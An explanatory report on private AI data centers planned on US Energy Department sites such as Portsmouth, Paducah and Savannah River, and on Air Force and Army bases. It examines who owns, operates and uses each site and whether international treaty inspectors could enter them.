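# Commercial AI data centers on US Energy Department and military land, and whether international inspectors could enter them

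## Why private data centers on government land raise an inspection question

The former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in southern Ohio enriched uranium for American defense during the Cold War. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing federal land there for a data center campus. The tenant will be OpenAI (2026), the private company that makes ChatGPT. It wants the campus partly for frontier training, which produces AI models at or near the state of the art.

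Governments have begun to discuss common rules for the most capable AI systems. A rule about training would be of little use to a rival state that could not check compliance, and a campus the size of Portsmouth would be among the first places to check. Government ownership of the land complicates inspection. The United States has let foreign inspectors into its nuclear-weapons complex only under narrow conditions, and it has negotiated treaty clauses that allow it to keep some places closed. It is unclear whether such clauses would also protect a commercial tenant's computers from inspection. No international agreement on AI provides for inspections, so the evidence is indirect and comes from the leases, exemptions in other treaties and laws, past inspections at American nuclear sites, and published proposals for AI agreements.

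### AI data centers and how to measure them

A data center is a building or campus full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to run them. An AI data center differs mostly in its hardware. It uses accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need, connected by links fast enough for many thousands of them to work on a single job. Operators use them mainly for training and inference. In training, the accelerators process enormous quantities of text, images and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well, which can take months. In inference, the finished model responds to its users. Much of the same hardware can do either job, and an operator can switch it over in software. An inspector who counts the accelerators in a hall therefore learns how much computing the hall could do, but little about what it is being used for.

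The industry usually gives the size of data centers in watts. Each accelerator needs a fairly predictable amount of electricity, so the power that reaches the computers limits how many accelerators can run at once. If each one draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of memory, networking and storage, then 8 gigawatts (8 billion watts) would run about 4 million accelerators. At 3 kilowatts each, the number falls to about 2.7 million. Power is only a rough measure of computing capacity, because the draw per accelerator can vary and newer chips do more arithmetic per watt than older ones. But it is useful for checking a site from a distance, because substations, transmission lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide.

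Figures in gigawatts do not always measure the same thing. The Department of Energy gives 10 gigawatts for data center development at Portsmouth, while OpenAI gives about 8 "gigawatts-IT", which counts only power delivered to the computers and excludes cooling and losses. The two figures may describe the same plan, since an extra quarter for cooling and losses would be normal, but neither document gives the conversion. An agreement that set a threshold in gigawatts would have to specify which measure it used.

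US policy already uses electrical power to define which data centers it covers. Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, covers any facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. Portsmouth is to have roughly eighty times that much. The definition does not distinguish sites that train frontier models from sites that only answer users' questions, which is convenient for a permitting office but would be much less so for a treaty about training.

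### The agencies and their land

The Department of Energy is largely a nuclear-weapons and science department. It inherited the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and still owns most of their land. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the department, has run the weapons program since 2000. Other offices fund basic research, promote civilian energy and clean up closed plants.

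Portsmouth belongs to the department's cleanup office, not to NNSA. It has a weapons history but is not a working weapons plant, so a clause that protects the nuclear-weapons program might or might not cover it. The federal reservation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, contains both a large open-science laboratory and Y-12, an NNSA plant that makes uranium parts for warheads.

The department owns seventeen research institutions called national laboratories. At all but one, a contractor employs the staff and runs daily operations. The contractor is typically a university, a company, or a nonprofit that such institutions set up together. Three of the laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain nuclear weapons for NNSA. Several others do mostly unclassified science and regularly host researchers from abroad. These sites have combined government ownership with private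 operation since the 1940s, long before anyone proposed putting a commercial AI company on the grounds.

A military installation is a base, camp, post, shipyard or similar place under the authority of one of the military departments. Its commander controls who enters. Installations often include land that the service wants to keep but isn't currently using, and federal law allows the service to lease it out for money or in-kind services. The military calls this an enhanced use lease. A company can therefore put up a purely commercial building inside a military installation.

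### How the government came to offer the land

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for federal sites that private companies could lease, with conditions, for AI data centers. KRWG's *US energy department invites AI data center development at Los Alamos* reports that Biden wanted to remove obstacles to construction and encourage builders to use renewable power. Trump began reversing most of Biden's AI policy but at first kept this order in place. "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers," he said that January.

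The Department of Energy followed in April 2025 with a list of 16 sites and a request for information, which asks companies for ideas before an agency commits to a program or invites bids. The sites included Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge, according to KRWG, and Portsmouth, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. The department advertised the sites' existing infrastructure, especially for energy, and the prospect of quick permits for new nuclear plants. It was responding to rising demand for power. By its own estimate, which KRWG cites, the electricity that American data centers need had tripled in a decade and could double or triple again by 2028, to as much as 12% of the country's supply. Uranium enrichment plants use more electricity than almost any other kind of factory, so a site built around one appeals to a developer who cannot get a grid connection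 elsewhere.

On July 23, 2025, Trump replaced Biden's order with his own, number 14318. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says the older order would have burdened builders on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Both presidents wanted private AI data centers on federal land but differed over the terms.

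Section 9 of the new order covers land and gives the departments different instructions. The Energy and Interior Departments "shall" offer authorizations for sites that their secretaries identify after consulting industry, and must consult the Commerce Department about which companies should receive them. The Secretary of Defense has more discretion. The order provides for competitive leases on military installations when the secretary thinks them necessary or desirable. These leases are meant to support the military's energy, workforce and mission needs, and are "subject to security and force protection considerations". That phrase is the closest the order comes to addressing who may enter a leased site, and the order has no provision on foreign visitors or international inspection.

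The order is also ambiguous about whether these projects count as national-security undertakings. Its opening section lists AI data centers among technologies "essential to national security", as well as to economic prosperity and scientific leadership. But under its operative definitions, a project can qualify for federal help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A data center can therefore qualify on its investment or electrical load alone, without anyone finding that it serves a security purpose. A government could later cite the opening section as grounds for keeping inspectors out of a leased site, or cite the definitions as grounds for admitting them.

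In what the law firm Pillsbury calls a parallel announcement, the Department of Energy chose four sites for the first round of private development: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah enrichment plant in Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium for warheads. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the program as a way to "accelerate the next Manhattan Project". Portsmouth was not among the four, and the department announced its partnership there only in March 2026. By August, Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) was describing a wider push to bring gas-powered data center campuses to several Cold War nuclear sites.

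### How states check a treaty

Arms-control treaties use a fairly standard set of tools to check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has its own international inspectors, includes most of them.

Each member state first declares to the treaty body what relevant things it has and where. Under the chemical convention, these include stockpiles, former weapons factories and certain commercial chemical plants. The AI equivalent would presumably be a list of data centers above some size, with figures for their power or accelerators. Inspectors then routinely inspect the declared sites to check whether the declaration is true. Rules set in advance cover how often they visit, how much notice they give and which parts of a site they may see. A routine inspection does not mean that anyone has accused the state of a violation.

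Routine inspections cannot catch a state that leaves a site off its list, and challenge inspections are meant to deal with that case. One state names a location on another's territory, declared or undeclared, says what it suspects, and asks for inspectors to go there at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years. Diplomats have tended to regard a challenge as a serious political step, and the right is a weaker deterrent when no one uses it.

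Hosts have legitimate secrets, which may have nothing to do with the treaty. The usual compromise is managed access, which lets the host cover, remove or withhold sensitive things as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host may remove sensitive papers from an office, shroud equipment, let inspectors into a random selection of rooms, or log off its computers. Logging off the computers hinders a chemical inspection very little, because the evidence is in the tanks and pipes. At an AI data center, inspectors would be there to examine the computers, so negotiators of an AI agreement could not adopt that measure unchanged.

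An exemption goes further than managed access because it puts something entirely beyond the inspectors' reach. The best-known American examples are the national-security exemptions that the United States has obtained in its dealings with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and plants. An exemption may cover a place, an activity or a piece of information, so its wording affects whether it applies to a private company working on government land. An exemption for land in the weapons complex would cover everything there, including a commercial tenant. An exemption for weapons work alone would cover the tenant only if the tenant did such work.

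No agreement on AI has any of this machinery, and current diplomacy is some distance from it. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Britain, which leads the G20 group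 of large economies in 2027, wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of its four proposed guardrails would let independent experts check how developers manage risks, but the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions no treaty inspectors. Krasodomski (2026) says in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs support from both Washington and Beijing.

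### Four questions about a site

The data centers planned under the two presidents' orders are better described as hybrid sites than as government or private sites. A hybrid site is a computing site where government and private parties share the roles of landowner, owner, operator or user. The answers to four questions determine what kind of hybrid a site is.

1. Who owns the land? The landowner may control the gate, and exemptions that attach to a place attach here.
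2. Who owns the machines? Their owner knows how many there are and would have to supply the figures for a declaration.
3. Who operates them? The operator holds the logs and the keys, and is the party that could actually show an inspector anything.
4. Who uses them? The user decides what the machines compute, and so whether the secrets at stake are commercial or military.

At an ordinary commercial data center, private parties own the land, own the machines, operate them and use them. At a classified NNSA supercomputer, the government owns the land and the machine and uses it, while a contractor operates it. Portsmouth falls between the two. The Energy Department controls part of the land and the rest is private. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will use it under a 20-year lease. In its announcement, OpenAI names SB Energy as the data center's owner but does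 not separately specify who will own the accelerators. The financing that Axios describes covers "land, power and shell", which excludes the chips.

The same four questions apply to every site, whether it is on Energy Department land, on a military base or inside a national laboratory. The answers can differ between two buildings on the same site, and they can change during a lease. The fourth answer can change most easily, because a company that rents computing for its own products can start serving a defense customer on the same machines.

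## AI data centers leased on Energy Department land

The Energy Department has offered land to private AI developers at five sites, and the projects are at different stages. At Portsmouth, OpenAI has agreed to take about 8 IT-gigawatts of computing. At Paducah, in Kentucky, the department has chosen a developer but has not named a company that will use the computers. NNSA is negotiating a lease at Savannah River, in South Carolina. The department has turned down the proposals it received for Oak Ridge, at least for now. In Idaho, it asked for applications in September 2025 and planned to choose among them that December.

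The program has run well behind its first timetable. In July 2025 the department named its first four sites and said it could choose partners by the end of that year, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. It was also evaluating other sites. The department didn't announce developers for Paducah and Savannah River until July 2026. By then Portsmouth, which was added late, was further along than either.

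### Portsmouth, Ohio

For the Portsmouth project, the department leases federal land to an affiliate of SB Energy, a developer that belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SB Energy then leases the finished data center to OpenAI. OpenAI says its lease lasts 20 years, although Axios reported 10.

OpenAI's deal appears to be further along than the land lease. OpenAI announced an agreement for the capacity on August 17, 2026. In March the Department of Energy had described itself as already leasing the land, and in April its cleanup office wrote of a data center "on leased land" in *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026). But on August 26, 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that, according to a department spokesman, the department was still working to complete and sign leases at Portsmouth and Paducah.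 The department may have signed for only some of the land, or it may have spoken too soon in the spring. It seems safer to assume that the land lease was unfinished in late August.

The campus would cover several thousand acres at and around the old enrichment plant, according to a summary of proposed terms that Pike County (2026) published in November. The department has already cleaned up its share of the land for reuse. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how the campus is split between federal and private land or where individual buildings would stand. An inspector might find two identical halls a few hundred yards apart, with only one of them on federal land.

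Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, will supply all the chips, though it remains unclear who will own them. Axios reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the deal could allow several generations of the company's hardware to be used at the site. That would complicate a declaration based on counting accelerators. SB Energy and its tenant could keep the same buildings and grid connection, replace the chips every few years, and greatly raise the site's computing capacity with little visible change from outside.

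SB Energy will operate the data center, but it may not have all the evidence an inspector would need. Data center landlords commonly run the building, including its power, cooling and guards, and leave the tenant to run the computers. If SB Energy and OpenAI divide the work that way, SB Energy would control access to the building, while OpenAI would hold the records of what the machines had computed. An inspection of training would probably need both. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this split, as it calls OpenAI "the customer" and describes OpenAI and Nvidia working together on the design, testing and commissioning of the site.

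OpenAI plans to use the campus to train frontier models and meet growing demand for its products. In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), published five months before OpenAI joined the project, the Department of Energy said the campus "could have dedicated support" for research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. Neither the department's announcement nor OpenAI's sets aside any computing for a government agency. On present plans the campus is commercial, but the wording of the department's March announcement leaves room for a later contract with a weapons laboratory or the military.

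Most of the campus also depends on unbuilt power plants. The first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the total, are due in 2028 and can largely use the existing network of the regional utility, AEP. The rest needs new transmission lines and new generation, including 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants that Japan is helping to pay for with $33.3 billion under a trade agreement. SB Energy and AEP Ohio plan to spend $4.2 billion on transmission, including four substations and 765-kilovolt lines, according to the Department of Energy. OpenAI expects construction to continue through 2032 and makes the project conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

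The financing is more secure for the first half of the campus than for the second. OpenAI will pay only as SB Energy completes capacity. To reassure SB Energy's lenders, Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in conditional lease and power payments, according to a securities filing that Axios cites. According to OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia's credit support is for the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts, a little over half of the planned total.

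In a term sheet dated November 18, 2026, Pike County officials proposed terms for an agreement with SB Energy and asked for public comments before concluding it. They expected construction to begin in 2026, which left about six weeks. They also scheduled a $100 million payment for the closing of construction financing on the first building, which they treated as a future event.

The term sheet allows for up to 17 data center buildings. If SB Energy built all of them and reached 8 IT-gigawatts, each would average about 470 megawatts of computing, enough for roughly 235,000 accelerators at 2 kilowatts apiece. The first 800 megawatts would fill fewer than two buildings of that size. Under the proposed terms, the company would pay about $5.4 million a year in place of property taxes for each building in operation. Outside observers might therefore be able to tell from the accounts of a rural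 Ohio county how many buildings were running, but not what the computers inside were doing.

The department is still decontaminating and demolishing the old nuclear plant beside the campus, and SB Energy has promised money to speed this up. Centrus Energy, an American company, has also operated a small centrifuge enrichment plant on the same federal reservation since 2023. Centrifuge designs are closely held because a state could use them to make bomb material. The department doesn't say in its fact sheet whether the leased land lies inside a guarded perimeter. The private land presumably lies outside one, and the department would have good practical reasons to fence off the cleaned-up land from the demolition and enrichment areas.

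### Paducah, Kentucky

Paducah resembles Portsmouth on a smaller scale. Both are closed uranium enrichment plants that the department's cleanup office is trying to put back to use, and data centers at both would run on new gas power. In July 2026 the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). NextEra Energy, a large power company, would build and own 2 gigawatts of gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The department expects construction to finish in 2031.

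Kentucky's utility regulators must approve the power contract, and the department still had a lease to complete in late August. Axios called the plans "early stage" that month.

Only two of the four questions have clear answers at Paducah. The federal government owns the site, as BNN Bloomberg's *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site* (2026) confirms, and Brookfield would operate the campus. The department puts the total investment at more than $100 billion, all of it private. That probably includes the computers, since buildings and power plants of this size would cost much less by themselves, but the department does not say who would buy or own the accelerators, or which company would use them.

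Who uses the campus could greatly affect an inspection. Brookfield might lease all of it to one AI company, as SB Energy is doing, or divide it among many customers. With many customers, inspectors would have to handle each company's commercial secrets separately, and a training run might occupy only a few halls while the others did something else. The department also describes the campus as a place for both AI and high-performance computing, a wide category that includes weather models, drug research and simulations of nuclear explosions. Nothing in the announcement suggests weapons work at Paducah, but the description would not exclude it.

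The data center would share its site with a cleanup project throughout its working life. The Paducah plant shut down in 2013, and the department has projected that cleaning up the roughly 3,550-acre site will take until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Workers have to demolish buildings, take apart the machines that enriched the uranium, remove refrigerant and treat a large plume of contaminated groundwater. If Brookfield finishes the campus in 2031 and the cleanup ends in 2065, the two will overlap for 34 years.

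Some of that work involves secrets. The enrichment machines at Paducah, called converters, forced uranium gas through porous barriers whose design the government still classifies, even though the process is obsolete. The department would have reason to keep foreign visitors away from the converters, whoever occupied the land next to them. But it plans to redevelop only "portions" of the site, and in its announcement it did not map them or state whether they fall within a guarded area. If the data center had its own road and fence, the converters would be a weak reason to keep inspectors out of it.

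### Savannah River, South Carolina

NNSA, the weapons agency, is offering the land at Savannah River, whereas the department's cleanup office manages Portsmouth and Paducah. In September 2025, NNSA invited proposals for ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres (NNSA, 2025). It wanted American companies to build, operate and eventually dismantle the data centers and their power supply under long-term leases.

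In July 2026, NNSA (2026) chose Amentum, a longtime government engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center. The site would also have about 2 gigawatts of generation, fueled by natural gas at first and nuclear power later. Amentum's partner for the digital side is DC BLOX, a data center company, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). NNSA said that its choice of Amentum "does not constitute a final lease award" and that any lease would depend on permits, federal approvals, and safety and security evaluations. The Energy Department listed no security evaluation among the remaining steps at Paducah. The project with Amentum was still in development in December, according to Van Brimmer's *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (2026).

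The government owns the land, and under the 2025 solicitation the private tenant would operate the data center. NNSA has not named the companies that would own or use the accelerators. Officials and executives have tended to describe the project in national-security terms. When NNSA invited proposals, its administrator, Brandon Williams, compared the agency's own use of AI to the Manhattan Project. Amentum's chief executive, John Heller, said that AI, energy resilience and national security were becoming more interconnected. Such remarks are normal in announcements by a weapons agency and its contractor and don't show that NNSA intends to use the machines, but they make a government customer seem more likely at Savannah River than at Portsmouth, where a private company has already signed an agreement for the computing.

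The work near the data center is also more sensitive at Savannah River than at Portsmouth and Paducah. Those two sites have old enrichment secrets to protect, but Savannah River will be making warhead parts while the data center runs. The government built Savannah River in the 1950s to make plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons, and its reactors produced about 36 tonnes of plutonium by 1988. Much of the work there now is cleanup and nuclear waste management, but NNSA still handles tritium at the site and is building a plant to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. In October 2026 the agency set a budget of $23.5 billion for that plant's main building, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

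It is hard to tell how close a data center would be to the weapons buildings. Savannah River covers 310 square miles, and the ten tracts make up less than 2% of it, so a data center could be next to those buildings or many miles away. NNSA's solicitation announcement does not identify which tracts, if any, are inside a guarded perimeter, and its July announcement does not identify which ones Amentum would use. The site is so large that knowing a data center is inside the outer boundary does little to help predict what an inspector would see or pass on the way there.

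### Oak Ridge and Idaho

No company is in line to lease land at Oak Ridge for a data center. The department offered two parcels there in the autumn of 2025 and received proposals before the December 1 deadline. Pounds reported in August 2026 that the department was rejecting them for now to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky. The spokesman, Ben Williams, gave no other reason and said the department had not yet decided whether Oak Ridge would have large data centers in the future.

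The two parcels are on the same federal reservation but have different surroundings. One covers 95 acres west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a local road meets a state highway. The other covers 150 acres at East Tennessee Technology Park, the former home of the K-25 plant, which enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. More than half of this parcel belongs to a national historical park. The government seems unlikely to put armed guards around a place it has set aside for the public to learn about the bomb, so a tenant there would probably be outside any secure area. It is harder to judge from the description alone whether a tenant on the parcel near the laboratory would be too.

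Oak Ridge nevertheless has much sensitive nuclear work. Y-12, the NNSA uranium plant, is on the same reservation. The cleanup office has also transferred more than 2,500 acres to the community for business use, and several nuclear fuel companies have announced plans for this land. Orano plans an enrichment plant, LIS Technologies is developing laser enrichment, and BWXT is working on enriched fuel for national-security purposes, according to the Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State Launches Nation’s Next American Energy* (2026). An AI company could also build on transferred land. It would have weapons-related neighbors but no federal landlord, roughly the reverse of a tenant's position in the historical park.

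Idaho National Laboratory has by far the most land on offer. The Department of Energy identified about 44,000 acres (69 square miles) in *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, while the law firm Hogan Lovells put the area open to leasing at up to 100,000 acres in *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. The department wanted projects that combined data centers with new sources of power, especially small nuclear reactors. It planned to make its first selections by December 19, 2025 and then accept more applications, according to ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 18 No. 34*. The outcome is unclear. The Associated Press's July 2026 report described the projects at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River but did not mention one in Idaho.

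No tenant has been named in Idaho, but the department's nuclear energy office invited private companies to finance, own, operate and eventually decommission whatever they built there. Applicants could also discuss providing computing to the department, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). A company that did so would own and operate the machines and share their use with the government, perhaps in the same building. The laboratory is mainly a center for research on civilian reactors, but its desert site also includes the Naval Reactors Facility, where the Navy examines and stores spent fuel from its submarines and aircraft carriers. With 44,000 acres or more, there should be plenty of room to keep a data center away from that facility.

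### How large the planned sites are

When complete, the Portsmouth data center would have about eight and a half times the IT power of the largest AI data center in operation, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis. The research group Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's IT power at 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). Each of Portsmouth's 17 buildings would have, on average, half that much.

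Paducah and Savannah River are harder to compare, because their announced figures don't specify whether they include cooling and losses. If they do, and if the ratio of IT power to total power is the same as at Portsmouth, where the department's 10 gigawatts may correspond to OpenAI's 8, Paducah would have about 1.4 IT-gigawatts, 1.5 times as much as Colossus 2. Savannah River would have about 0.8, slightly less than Colossus 2. If the figures exclude cooling and losses, both sites would have a quarter more IT power than these estimates.

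Portsmouth makes up nearly four fifths of the planned total at the three sites with developers. Exempting the other two from inspection would still leave a serious gap, since each would be about as large as the biggest data center in use today. But Portsmouth could hold more computing than several such sites together, and it is the only one of the three where a company that develops frontier models has said it will train them.

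These comparisons will change by the time the sites open. Portsmouth's first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, would be smaller than Colossus 2 already is. If an agreement came into force that year, Portsmouth would have a fairly ordinary frontier data center, with plans to grow tenfold. Private campuses elsewhere will also have grown. OpenAI itself is planning one near Savannah, Georgia, downriver from the NNSA site, which Van Brimmer counts among the country's largest data centers by energy use.

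The table gives the position according to the latest dated accounts, which for Portsmouth and Savannah River run to November and December 2026.

| Site | Landowner | Developer | User | Planned power | Status | Sensitive neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Energy Department (cleanup office) and private owners | SB Energy | OpenAI | About 8 IT-gigawatts | OpenAI's agreement signed; land lease apparently unfinished in August 2026; construction still ahead in mid-November | Cleanup of the old enrichment plant; a working centrifuge plant |
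| Paducah, Kentucky | Energy Department (cleanup office) | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | Not named | 1.8 gigawatts | Announced July 2026; lease unfinished in August; completion planned for 2031 | Cleanup of the old enrichment plant until 2065 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Energy Department (NNSA) | Amentum, with DC BLOX | Not named | 1 gigawatt | Lease under negotiation | Tritium work, a future plutonium pit plant, nuclear waste |
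| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Energy Department | None | None | Not set | On hold; department turned down the proposals | Y-12, a national laboratory, nuclear fuel companies |
| Idaho | Energy Department (nuclear energy office) | Unclear | Unclear | Not set | Applications invited September 2025; outcome unclear | Reactor research, spent fuel from Navy ships |

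## AI data centers leased on military bases

The Air Force and the Army are both offering unused base land to private data center developers under the same leasing statute. The Air Force wants rent, paid in money or in services to the base, and has no plans to use the computers. The Army wants some of the computing capacity in return. An Air Force site would therefore be much like an ordinary commercial data center, whereas an Army site would put commercial customers and military work, some of it classified, on the same campus. The first site is due to open at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 2027.

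### The Air Force wants rent

In October 2025 the Air Force asked for bids on about 3,100 acres at five bases. More than two thirds of the land is at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the service tests aircraft. The rest is at Davis-Monthan in Arizona (300 acres), Arnold in Tennessee (274), Robins in Georgia (219) and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey (193), according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers*.

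Private companies would finance, build, own and operate the data centers. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, a set of answers for bidders, the sites will "primarily support commercial use", and the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any Air Force use. A unit that later wanted computing from one of them would negotiate an agreement with the owner separate from the lease, so an inspector who had read only the lease might not know that a military customer was using the machines.

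Officials at Edwards say the rent might support gyms and chapels, among other things. A developer that builds a dedicated power source must also give the base first refusal on its electricity during a grid outage, so the power plant would have a military use even if the computers had none.

Bidders could build in phases, but each project had to reach at least 100 megawatts of computing capacity within a reasonable time. That is enough to power about 50,000 accelerators at 2 kilowatts each, and is roughly a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Defense One reported that bidders also had to show that they had built three AI data centers of at least 100 megawatts in the previous three years, which must have ruled out all but a few large builders.

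The plans for the base fence may matter more to an inspector than the plans for the buildings. The Air Force told bidders it would try to move the base perimeter so that a data center had its own entrance, separate from base security. If a parcel's location made that impractical, construction workers and operators would have to meet the base's security requirements. The Edwards parcels lie around the inside of the perimeter, which should make a new fence easier to build. An inspector could reach the data center without entering the base if the fence were moved, but the base commander would control access if it stayed where it was.

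The service planned to choose companies by January 2026. Its answers to bidders were written before that choice and do not name any winners. It later widened the search to three sites in Alaska, according to the Chinese business journalist 李 in *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"). These are Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear, a Space Force station with radars used to detect ballistic missiles. 李 wrote that most of the military's newer data center projects were still at the bidding or evaluation stage and had no formal contracts.

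### The Army wants computing

The Army's program began on terms similar to the Air Force's. In January 2026 it invited bids for commercial data centers at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Dugway Proving Ground, a remote test range in Utah. The notice, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), offered 50-year leases to companies that would design, finance, build, own and operate the data centers, then restore the land. Tenants could pay in cash, in kind or both, but the total had to be at least the lease's fair market value. Each project had to be viable without any commitment from the Army, which said it aimed to get the highest financial return from its land.

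In March the Army conditionally selected Carlyle, a global investment firm, to develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. It also conditionally selected CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that the investment firms KKR and BlackRock manage, to develop about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) gives fiscal year 2027 as the start of operations at Fort Bliss and fiscal year 2029 as the start at Dugway.

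By this time the Army was describing the deal as an exchange of land for computing. A spokesperson said in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* that the Army would take "a key portion" of the dedicated computing capacity instead of cash. The developers could sell the excess commercially. This is consistent with the January notice, which allowed payment in kind. It would also make the Army a user of the site from the start, which the Air Force does not intend to be.

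David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, said in April that the first phase of the Fort Bliss complex would have about 100 megawatts of computing and that the whole complex would need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). El Paso's utility has about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity for its entire system. A month later the local congresswoman, Veronica Escobar, put the project at close to 2.5 gigawatts. The higher figure could include cooling and electrical losses that the lower one leaves out, or the plan may have changed. Either figure would make Fort Bliss more than twice the size of Colossus 2.

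Plans for Dugway are less specific. The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a 134-member tribe with land in the same county, says the data center would use 500 megawatts, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*. The Army had not described the technology it expected there.

Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*, citing the Financial Times, puts the cost of each project at $2 billion. That seems far too low for a completed campus at Fort Bliss, since the smaller Paducah project is to cost more than $100 billion. The $2 billion may cover only the first phase or exclude the computers.

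### How much computing the Army would get, and how much would be classified

The Army and the developers were still negotiating the economic terms of the leases when the spokesperson described the leases to Truthout. Bisnow reported that the Army would be entitled to a percentage of each facility's capacity but did not give the figure. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle is to use most of the capacity for its own business, which puts the Army's share below half. The military would have access to what The Texas Tribune called "a more secure portion". There is no equivalent statement for Dugway.

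A share below half could be very large or very small. Nearly half of a 3-gigawatt campus would be bigger than the largest AI data center operating today, but the rent alone might buy very little computing. If an appraiser valued the Fort Bliss lease at $10,000 an acre per year, the rent would total about $14 million a year. If the Army took all of it in computing at $2 per accelerator-hour, it would get year-round use of roughly 800 accelerators, which would draw less than 2 megawatts. Both prices are guesses, and the true ones could easily be several times higher or lower. Even so, for the Army to receive hundreds of megawatts, Carlyle would probably have to give it much more than the land was worth, or the Army would have to buy the rest.

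The Army expects some of the computing to be classified. In Defense One's *The Army wants to build a better data center*, Colonel John Oliver, Fitzgerald's executive officer, described a campus with a commercial side, a classified military data side and its own power generation. Army officials have mentioned drone swarms, targeting, simulations and real-time analysis of operations as possible uses. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, added another, the database of every soldier's pay and entitlements. Most of this is inference, simulation or storage, and none of it obviously requires training frontier models.

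Neither Oliver's account nor the Army's announcement explains how the two sides would be separated. The military could have its own fenced building, or a locked hall in a building it shared with commercial customers. With separate buildings, inspectors could examine the commercial machines without going near the classified ones. In a shared building, classified equipment might be on the other side of a wall, and the Army would have a better reason to restrict the visit. The military normally keeps classified networks physically apart from unclassified ones, so the two kinds of work seem unlikely to run on the same machines at the same time. But the owner could switch a hall between commercial and military use during a 50-year lease, and inspectors who had counted its accelerators one year might not be allowed in the next.

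### Whether the Army has signed the leases

Reports conflict on these leases. In July, Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), summarizing Politico's reporting, said the Defense Department was already leasing land to private companies for data centers. In December, In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* reported that Carlyle had leased the land at Fort Bliss. It also cited Military.com reporter Adam Gramegna's claim that two of the military's projects were "real deals".

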